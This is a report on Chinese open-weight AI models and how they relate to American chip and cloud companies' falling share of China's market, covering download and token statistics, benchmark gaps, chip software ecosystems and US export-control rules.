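# The concentration of open-weight AI development in China and American chip and cloud companies' share of the Chinese market

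## Open-weight models, AI chips and China's market: the background

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2025, Chinese companies have made most of the leading ones. Over roughly the same period, American chipmakers have lost much of their share of China's market for AI chips, the processors that run such models. According to the research firm IDC, Nvidia, the largest American chipmaker, held 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Some people in the industry think the two developments are connected, while others attribute the lost sales to the American and Chinese governments and think the models have little to do with them.

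### Open and closed models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and customers use the model through the developer's own application, such as ChatGPT, or through a paid interface that lets their programs send it requests. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately or train it further on their own data, within the terms of the licence.

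People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, wrote *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* partly to stop companies from using the label for models with restrictive licences. Meta's LLaMa was an early case. Meta released the weights and the code that runs them in February 2023, but its licence limited commercial reuse. Many developers also want to see the training data, as a researcher explained for PBS, but few companies publish it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) notes that most models people describe as open are only open-weight. The difference hardly matters for chip sales, because the weights are enough to run a model on any hardware that has the software for it.

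Most people download the weights from Hugging Face, a public online library of models. The chipmaker Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026 that it would buy the site for $12.9 billion, according to Kyal's *Nvidia postQ* (2026), written for S&P Global.

Five Chinese developers appear repeatedly in this report. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones despite American limits on chip exports. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime founded MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in 2021.

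These companies give away the weights but can still charge for use, because most customers would rather pay the developer to run the model than run it themselves. Their prices are low. According to Fortune (2026), a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 for Fable 5, a closed model by the American company Anthropic.

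### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games. Each accelerator combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which holds the numbers and feeds them to the logic. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the logic and pass data to it over thousands of tiny wires.

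Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its parameters, or weights, a little at a time. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly exchange results, and they sit idle while waiting for data, so training speed depends on the network between them as well as on the speed of each chip.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer token by token and rereads the model's weights each time, so its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. A chip can therefore be a reasonable buy for one stage but a poor one for the other. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells separate versions of its Ascend 950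 for the two stages. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the memory bandwidth at 1.6 terabytes a second for the prefill version and 4 terabytes a second for the decode version.

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but users have to pay for the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Ascend 950PR, the prefill version of the chip, has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least eight just to hold the model. A free model can therefore still lead to a lot of hardware sales.

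Nvidia sells most of that hardware. It took in $96.2 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, $89.0 billion of it from data centres. AMD is its main American rival. In China, Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head are the suppliers gaining from the country's building boom, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Even Huawei is small beside Nvidia, having made about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expecting $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

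### Why software ties a model to a make of chip

Almost all AI developers build models in a general framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for the chip directly. The framework passes each operation to software that the chipmaker supplies. This software translates an instruction like "multiply these two grids of numbers" into steps the chip can carry out quickly, and it manages data transfer between chips. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN, which Huawei describes as a bridge between AI frameworks and its processors.

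The same weights file will load on either system, but the model's speed will differ, and software greatly affects it. Epoch AI reports that the choice of inference software alone can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Tuning a model for a chip means closing such gaps by rewriting the most-used routines, choosing number formats that the chip handles well, and dividing the model among chips so that they sit idle as little as possible. Some of this happens before training, when the developer picks a design that suits the available hardware. Much of it can be done after training by anyone, including the rival chipmaker.

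TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?* describes CUDA as having locked developers to Nvidia's hardware for nearly two decades, partly because Nvidia has blocked efforts to translate CUDA programs for other chips. Huawei did not release CANN until 2018. In August 2025 it announced that it would publish CANN's full source code, as China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported. Model makers have begun to add to CANN. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports that on December 1, 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. Other companies can now copy that work instead of each doing it themselves.

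Epoch AI sees the beginnings of a feedback loop in this. Nvidia's software improved partly because the leading laboratories kept finding and reporting its faults, and Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's. For now, Epoch AI judges Huawei's software, CANN, to be years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

### How cloud companies earn money from chips

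A cloud company buys chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. Some customers pay by the hour and others sign contracts for years of capacity. Many pay by the token to use a model that the cloud company runs for them, and never deal with the chips. If a chip costs $40,000 and rents for $3 an hour, renting it out for 80% of the year brings in about $21,000. Two years' rent would then roughly cover the purchase price, but not electricity, buildings or staff. An idle chip earns nothing and still loses value, so cloud companies try hard to keep their chips busy.

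The most relevant American cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. All four are among the chipmakers' biggest customers, and all but Oracle also compete with the chipmakers by designing their own chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Microsoft's Maia). Alibaba and Huawei run large clouds in China. A cloud company that rents out computing by the hour earns the same whether the customer runs an American model or a Chinese one. It loses revenue only if the customer moves to another cloud, for example because a model runs much better on chips the company does not offer.

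### The claim, link by link

The argument that Chinese open-weight models cost American companies sales has three links:

1. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models.
2. Those companies tune their models for Chinese chips.
3. American chip and cloud companies therefore lose sales they would otherwise have made.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a DeepSeek model appearing first on Huawei's chips would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Patel objected that an open model can run on any accelerator, and that American laboratories already move their models among Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Huang replied that such moves take a lot of work and that models run best on the hardware their makers built them for. He asked what would happen in the Middle East and the developing world if every model ran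 best, out of the box, on somebody else's system. Nvidia's annual filing of February 2026 also warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms.

Huang has also taken a position that seems to contradict this. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), when the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Washington. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company listed Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the models its chips run, as a point in its favour. The two positions are consistent because free models raise demand for whichever chips run them well. A Chinese model that runs best on Nvidia's hardware helps sell that hardware, so the effect on Nvidia depends largely on which chips the model is tuned for.

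Download counts and test scores can show where the leading models come from, but not which chips they are tuned for. That has to be judged from the chips developers used for training and how fast the finished models run on each make of chip. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier phases of training, a step beyond using them for inference. But these experiments do not show that the laboratories routinely train on domestic chips.

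The lost sales are the hardest part to establish, because that requires knowing what buyers would have done otherwise, and two other causes could account for the whole loss. American rules restrict which chips Nvidia and AMD may sell in China, and Beijing encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic ones (Associated Press, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, ABC News, 2026). Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have added to this encouragement by offering to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, for data centres that often run on Chinese chips. These policies would have moved purchases from Nvidia to Huawei even if every Chinese laboratory had kept its weights secret.

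Export controls may have contributed to both the growth of open models in China and the loss of American chip sales there. A laboratory that is short of chips has reason to use them sparingly, to publish its work so that others improve it, and to make the most of whatever Huawei can deliver. Luong leaves open whether China's preference for open models is a strategy or an adaptation to scarcity. If scarcity is the reason, open models and lost chip sales would rise together without either causing the other. Countries where buyers can choose freely between Nvidia and Huawei offer a better test. A shift towards Ascend chips there, among companies that use Chinese models, would be much stronger evidence of a causal link than anything that happens within China.

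### Whose sales, and which share

Chinese companies can get access to American chips through licensed sales, offshore compute or diversion. Licensed sales are chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, sold to customers in China under an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export rules. Offshore compute is computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China and use remotely. Chips in a Malaysian data centre count as sales to Malaysia even if a Beijing laboratory uses all of them. Diversion means that controlled chips reach China or Chinese users without the required licence, and surveys of the Chinese market may miss these chips entirely. Nvidia can therefore lose the market inside China while Chinese companies continue to use its chips.

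Market share figures can mislead because there are at least three ways to divide the same market. In a hypothetical example, chip A costs $30,000 and does six units of computing, while chip B costs $10,000 and does one. In a year, customers buy 100,000 of A and 300,000 of B.

| Measure | Chip A | Chip B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
| Revenue | $3 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
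| Computing power | 600,000 | 300,000 | 67% |

A's maker has a quarter of the market by units, half by revenue and two-thirds by computing power, and all three figures are correct. If sales of B double the next year while sales of A stay the same, A's share drops to 14% by units, 33% by revenue and 50% by computing power, even though its maker has sold the same number of chips for the same amount of money. A falling share can mean that a company lost sales, or that a rival filled demand the company could not or would not have served.

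American export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The decode version of the Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Analysts often use TPP to convert whole fleets of chips into "H100-equivalents". TPP leaves out memory and software, so it overstates the practical performance of chips whose makers are weak in either.

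A company's share of AI chip production can depend heavily on whether it is measured by number of chips or by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million for all markets worldwide, which gives Huawei about 20% of their combined total. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share under 4%.

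## Downloads, usage and test scores: where open-weight models are made

Chinese developers account for 17%, 41% or 56% of open-weight model downloads, depending on the study. All three figures come from the records of the website Hugging Face, and they differ mainly because the researchers counted different models and treated uploaders with no known country differently. China is ahead of the United States in all three.

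### The largest count of language models

The 56% is calculated from totals in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The report tracks about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare documents. It assigns each model to the country where the releasing organisation has its headquarters. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures up to July 2025, and since then Lambert and Brand have recorded every model's running total daily. Lambert campaigns for more investment in American open models, so he has some interest in showing how far behind they are, but the recent data are public and anyone can check them.

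| Headquarters | Downloads by March 2025 | Share | Downloads by March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 29% | 1,150 million | 56% |
| United States | 177 million | 52% | 723 million | 36% |
| Europe | 65 million | 19% | 163 million | 8% |

Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they were more than 400 million downloads ahead.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. It equals 1 when a single supplier has the whole market, and with three suppliers it cannot fall below 0.33. The regional shares give 0.39 for March 2025 and 0.45 for March 2026. Concentration by country rose only a little because American developers had nearly as large a share in 2025 as Chinese developers had a year later.

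Downloads are also concentrated by company. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, or 46% of the worldwide total, and Meta's Llama had 476.0 million, or 23%. These two families alone contribute 0.27 to a company-level concentration index, and American merger regulators consider a market above 0.18 highly concentrated.

Qwen also accounts for all of China's lead. Without it, the Chinese total drops to about 208 million, most of it from DeepSeek, which is less than a third of the American total. If Llama is also excluded, the American total is 247 million, still slightly ahead. So the shift from America to China has largely been a shift from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen.

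The same is true of derivatives, which people make by training an existing model further on their own data. In November 2023, 10% of new derivatives started from a Chinese model, and by February 2026, 70% did. Qwen alone accounted for 69%. Lambert and Brand identified each model's parent from a label that uploaders attach, and they excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only convert a model to another format.

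Most of Qwen's advantage comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At one byte per parameter, the smallest of the six takes up 0.6 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so downloading it does not necessarily lead anyone to buy or rent a data-centre chip.

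Models that need many accelerators have far fewer downloads than small ones. DeepSeek leads the largest size class, above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Its most popular model, R1, had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 206.8 million for one two-billion-parameter Qwen model. R1's users probably matter more than the Qwen model's for estimating chip demand.

### Why other studies give China 17% or 41%

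The lowest figure comes from a much broader survey, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025), which found that among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. It covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, speech models and the small text classifiers that Lambert and Brand leave out. Hugging Face supplied its complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. The survey counts only downloads of models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

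Both shares are small because more than half the downloads were not assigned to any country. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%, and international online groups had 23.8%. Many of these uploaders repackage other people's models. One group, lmstudio-community, converts popular models into formats that run on home computers, and it had 16.4% of all downloads, more than any company. When such a group repackages a Qwen model, downloads of that version count toward the group, not China, in the national table.

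China's 41% share of downloads comes from Hugging Face's post *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (2026) and covers February 2025 to February 2026. The American share for the same period was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. That leaves only 22.5% for everyone else, so Hugging Face must have left out most uploaders with no identified country or credited their downloads to the makers of the original models.

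Removing uploaders without a country from the figures of Longpre and colleagues leaves 42.4% of downloads. China's 17.1 points are 40% of that and America's 15.8 points are 37%, almost the same as Hugging Face's shares. The periods differ by six months, so the match is partly luck, but the treatment of uploaders without a country probably explains most of the gap between the 17% and 41% estimates of China's share.

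| Study | Models counted | Period | Downloads with no country | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Left out | 56% | 36% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Models on the site | February 2025 to February 2026 | At most 22.5% | 41% | 36.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models of all kinds | August 2024 to August 2025 | 57.6% | 17% | 16% |

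The rest of the gap, from 41% to 56%, probably comes from differences in the kinds of model included and how downloads are counted. Text generators, where China is strongest, made up only about a fifth of downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined for 2025. Lambert and Brand also count every request for a model file, including repeats, which seems to favour Qwen. In the de-duplicated figures, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%, whereas Qwen ranks ahead of DeepSeek in *The ATOM Report*. Timing explains some of the difference, since DeepSeek's R1 came out in the middle of the period.

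The 56% figure is the most relevant to the question of who makes the leading open models, because it compares the makers of original language models with one another. The 17% figure better describes who distributes the files people download. Longpre and colleagues warn against reading national download shares as a measure of geopolitical strength or commercial value.

### What the download counts miss

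Model downloads are often automated. Software companies run automatic tests each time a programmer changes their code, and many of these tests download a small model every time they run. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, automatically downloads an old Meta model with 125 million parameters that hardly anyone otherwise uses. Qwen's small models suit such tests, so its download totals probably include a great deal of this traffic.

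Large deployments cause the opposite error, an undercount. A bank that downloads Kimi once, copies it to its own servers and answers a million questions a day with it counts as one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, so their customers' use doesn't appear in Hugging Face's counts. Download counts therefore underrepresent the users who buy or rent the most hardware.

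The best-known counts of Chinese models also mostly cover users outside China, not the domestic market where American chipmakers have lost their share. Users in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face directly since 2023, and many download from ModelScope, Alibaba's model library. Mozilla's developer survey suggests that the uncounted use is large. Adoption of open models was 89% in Greater China and East Asia, against 70% in Western Europe, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*.

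Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's download figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. At the February 2026 rate in Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen would get about 920 million downloads in six months, less than a third of Alibaba's figure. Downloads may have grown a lot since February, and Alibaba may be counting more kinds of model or more websites.

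Counts of Qwen derivatives vary in the same way. Alibaba reported more than 300,000 in August. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the spring, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In the autumn it counted more than 170,000.

### Usage: tokens through OpenRouter

Tokens processed are a better guide to chip demand than downloads, since processing each token takes computing power. The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes weekly rankings. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly totals for the ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August.

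More recent figures also include closed models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, openly favours open source. In the week of August 3 to 9, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Chinese models therefore processed 79% of the two countries' combined total.

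These shares change quickly. Usage of American models had more than doubled in that week, and the growth rates in the same article imply that China's share a week earlier was about 87%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Tencent's Hy3 accounted for more than half of the Chinese models' tokens. Earlier, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had reached 27% of open-model tokens within about a month of its release. Many OpenRouter customers evidently switch models, which they can do by editing one line of code.

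OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, because the data cover a limited range of models and users and favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Companies that use Claude or GPT usually buy them directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's data omit that usage. They also omit most usage inside China, where people use the developers' own applications. The rankings are good evidence that programmers who shop around for cheap models often choose Chinese ones, but they don't reliably measure the world market.

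Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on the platform of Vercel, an American web-hosting company, in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. This figure covers open models from every country, so the Chinese share must be smaller. The People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has reported that Chinese models account for more than 30% of American companies' weekly tokens, citing an unnamed industry platform. If that platform is OpenRouter, the figure is biased towards customers looking for low prices.

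### American open-weight models

American models do better when downloads are ranked by model size than in the totals. In May 2026, they were the most downloaded in four of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand list.

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Maker | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | Alibaba | 206.8 million |
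| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million |

Lifetime download totals favour older models, and both Llamas date from 2024. To correct for age and size, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means that the model has matched the tenth-ranked one.

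OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which also has about 120 billion parameters, scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 throughout the period tracked. Models of this size need data-centre hardware, so these scores are better evidence about chip demand than the small-model totals.

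GPT-OSS 120B has little competition in its size class, however. The second most-downloaded model there is an old one from the French company Mistral, with 6.1 million downloads. Some Chinese models also score very well against others of their size. GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, and Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months. American companies can evidently still make open models that people want, but until recently they rarely tried to at the largest sizes.

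Meta's retreat explains much of the American decline. Its Llama models were the usual starting point for other developers in 2024, and Chinese laboratories built on them too. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and within months the company's share on OpenRouter had disappeared. The newer American entrants started from almost nothing. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's had 14.8 million and IBM's had 8.6 million. At its February pace, Qwen would pass their combined total of 54.1 million in about ten days.

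In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model that Chinese laboratories released had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. In the other two, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. These figures come from Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("In the past seven months, American open-source models 'copied homework' from China").

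Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adapted versions of Chinese models, which American companies had trained further, compressed, converted to another format or tuned for particular hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than any other company, and many of these were models they had optimised for their own chips. American chipmakers are therefore doing some of the tuning of Chinese models themselves, work that Jensen Huang says the models' makers would do for Huawei.

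Start-ups also build on Chinese models. The maker of the programming tool Cursor created its Composer model by further training a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Such a company appears in download statistics as a user of Chinese technology even if it does all its computing on American chips.

American developers released open models more often in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection published notable ones in the autumn. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, which has a permissive licence, had 1.25 million. On December 1 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the highest-scoring American open model.

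Chinese models still made up the majority of the most-liked open models in Hugging Face's autumn report (2026), published on November 30. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received a record of more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. The highest-ranked new Western model, a small version of Thinking Machines' second Inkling, was seventeenth.

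### Test scores

Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 passed Meta's best model on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a much larger lead in use, because most people pick the best open model available.

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable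 5.2, scored 368.

By this measure the best American open model is 84 days behind the best Chinese one. A model's lag behind the closed frontier also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days of its lag have accumulated since then. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, so an American company has come about as close to the closed frontier as Moonshot has with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

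The gap is similar on other measures. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one on September 1, 2026. The average gap has been eight points, or about four months. Mozilla estimated the gap from the work of METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind.

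Hugging Face's autumn report gives an estimate of two to five months. All these estimates concern the best open model from any country, and for most of 2025 and 2026 that model was Chinese.

An average of several tests hides large differences between kinds of work. In programming, Chinese models come close to the leaders. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69%, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. Mozilla also reports that Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for building websites when it came out.

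Open models trail closed ones by much more on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the open models scored below 10%. Flash is DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper line, but the other open models' low scores suggest that size is only part of the reason. Open models also trail at finding several facts scattered through a very long document, where DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

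In expert comparisons of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A gap of that size means the experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Many customers, though not all, would accept Kimi K3's lower-rated work for a third of the price. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of the tests in its own comparison, which gives them some room to present their models well.

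These scores are why developers who want an open model usually choose a Chinese one, but they are not evidence that Chinese models are winning customers from the best closed models on quality. When Chinese models do win those customers, it is probably because they are cheaper and customers can run them privately. A customer who moves from Claude to Kimi for these reasons can keep using American hardware.

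### Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai

Most of China's lead in downloads comes from two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, both based in Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people southwest of Shanghai. DeepSeek had 128.2 million downloads in January 2026. Adding that to the March total for Alibaba's Qwen gives the two companies at least 93% of China's downloads and more than half of the worldwide total in Lambert and Brand's data.

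The makers of large models are more spread out. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi are in Beijing, along with Baidu and ByteDance, which have published weights for some of their models. MiniMax is in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. All of them are subject to the same national chip rules, so a developer's city probably has little effect on the hardware its models run on.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

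*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a survey by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, offers five explanations for why Chinese companies give their models away and treats them as compatible. The first is that the models cost these companies relatively little. The bank UBS has estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to media reports that Global Times cites.

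Another reason to publish a model's weights is to reach foreign customers. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that a company whose model is slightly worse than GPT or Claude will struggle to sell it abroad as a closed product, especially if foreign customers distrust Chinese companies with their data. If the company publishes the weights, those customers can run the model on their own machines. The article attributes the worldwide spread of Chinese models to this advantage, despite their generally weaker performance.

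Alibaba's free models also help it sell cloud services. Rai reports that it offers Qwen through its large cloud business to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. Developers who already know Qwen are easier to sign up as cloud customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no cloud business of that size and rely more on charging for access to their models. That business is less secure, because any hosting company can download the same weights and undercut them. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price increase for an open model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes the long-term viability of these business models as uncertain.

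Competition probably did more than any plan to make open release the norm. Baidu and MiniMax had preferred to keep their models closed, but after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a closed model of similar quality was hard to sell because R1 was free. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many models as before.

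The shortage of chips gives laboratories a reason to let outsiders improve their models, and it is the only explanation that connects open release directly to American export controls. Luong adds that more users produce more improvements, which attract more users. But scarcity cannot be the only reason for open release, because Meta gave away Llama for years while buying as many chips as any company in the world.

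China's cabinet, the State Council, promotes open release in its AI-Plus directive, and Mozilla regards the policy as deliberate industrial strategy. But the directive dates from August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, by which time several of the large companies had already moved towards open release. Stanford HAI judges that state support has mattered a great deal but is not the only cause, and that this support is not guaranteed to continue.

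China's official support for open models may already be weakening. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under control, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Hsu (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, says that by August the authorities had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to some of the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would affect only future models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

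## Laws and official decisions: which American chips may be sold and bought

An American AI chip can legally reach a data centre in China only if the US government allows the export and the Chinese government allows the import. The US government has changed its position several times since 2022, mostly through published rules with exact thresholds and dates. The Chinese government has more often instructed companies privately or held up imports, so evidence of its decisions comes largely from unnamed sources cited by news agencies. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which American rules barely restricted until November 2026.

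### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which sort sensitive goods into numbered categories. Advanced AI chips are in category 3A090, and the computers built from them are in 4A090. An exporter may need a licence because of the destination, the customer or the intended use.

The regulations also set out how BIS will judge an application. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, and weighs each one separately under case-by-case review. It can therefore allow sales without dropping the licence requirement, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

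Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China but lists Macau separately, which is why its rules refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Nearly all the big buyers of AI chips in this group are Chinese.

### The first controls, October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on October 7, 2022. Its summary lists restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputer projects and dealings with certain organisations on the Entity List, as well as new controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency collects public comments.

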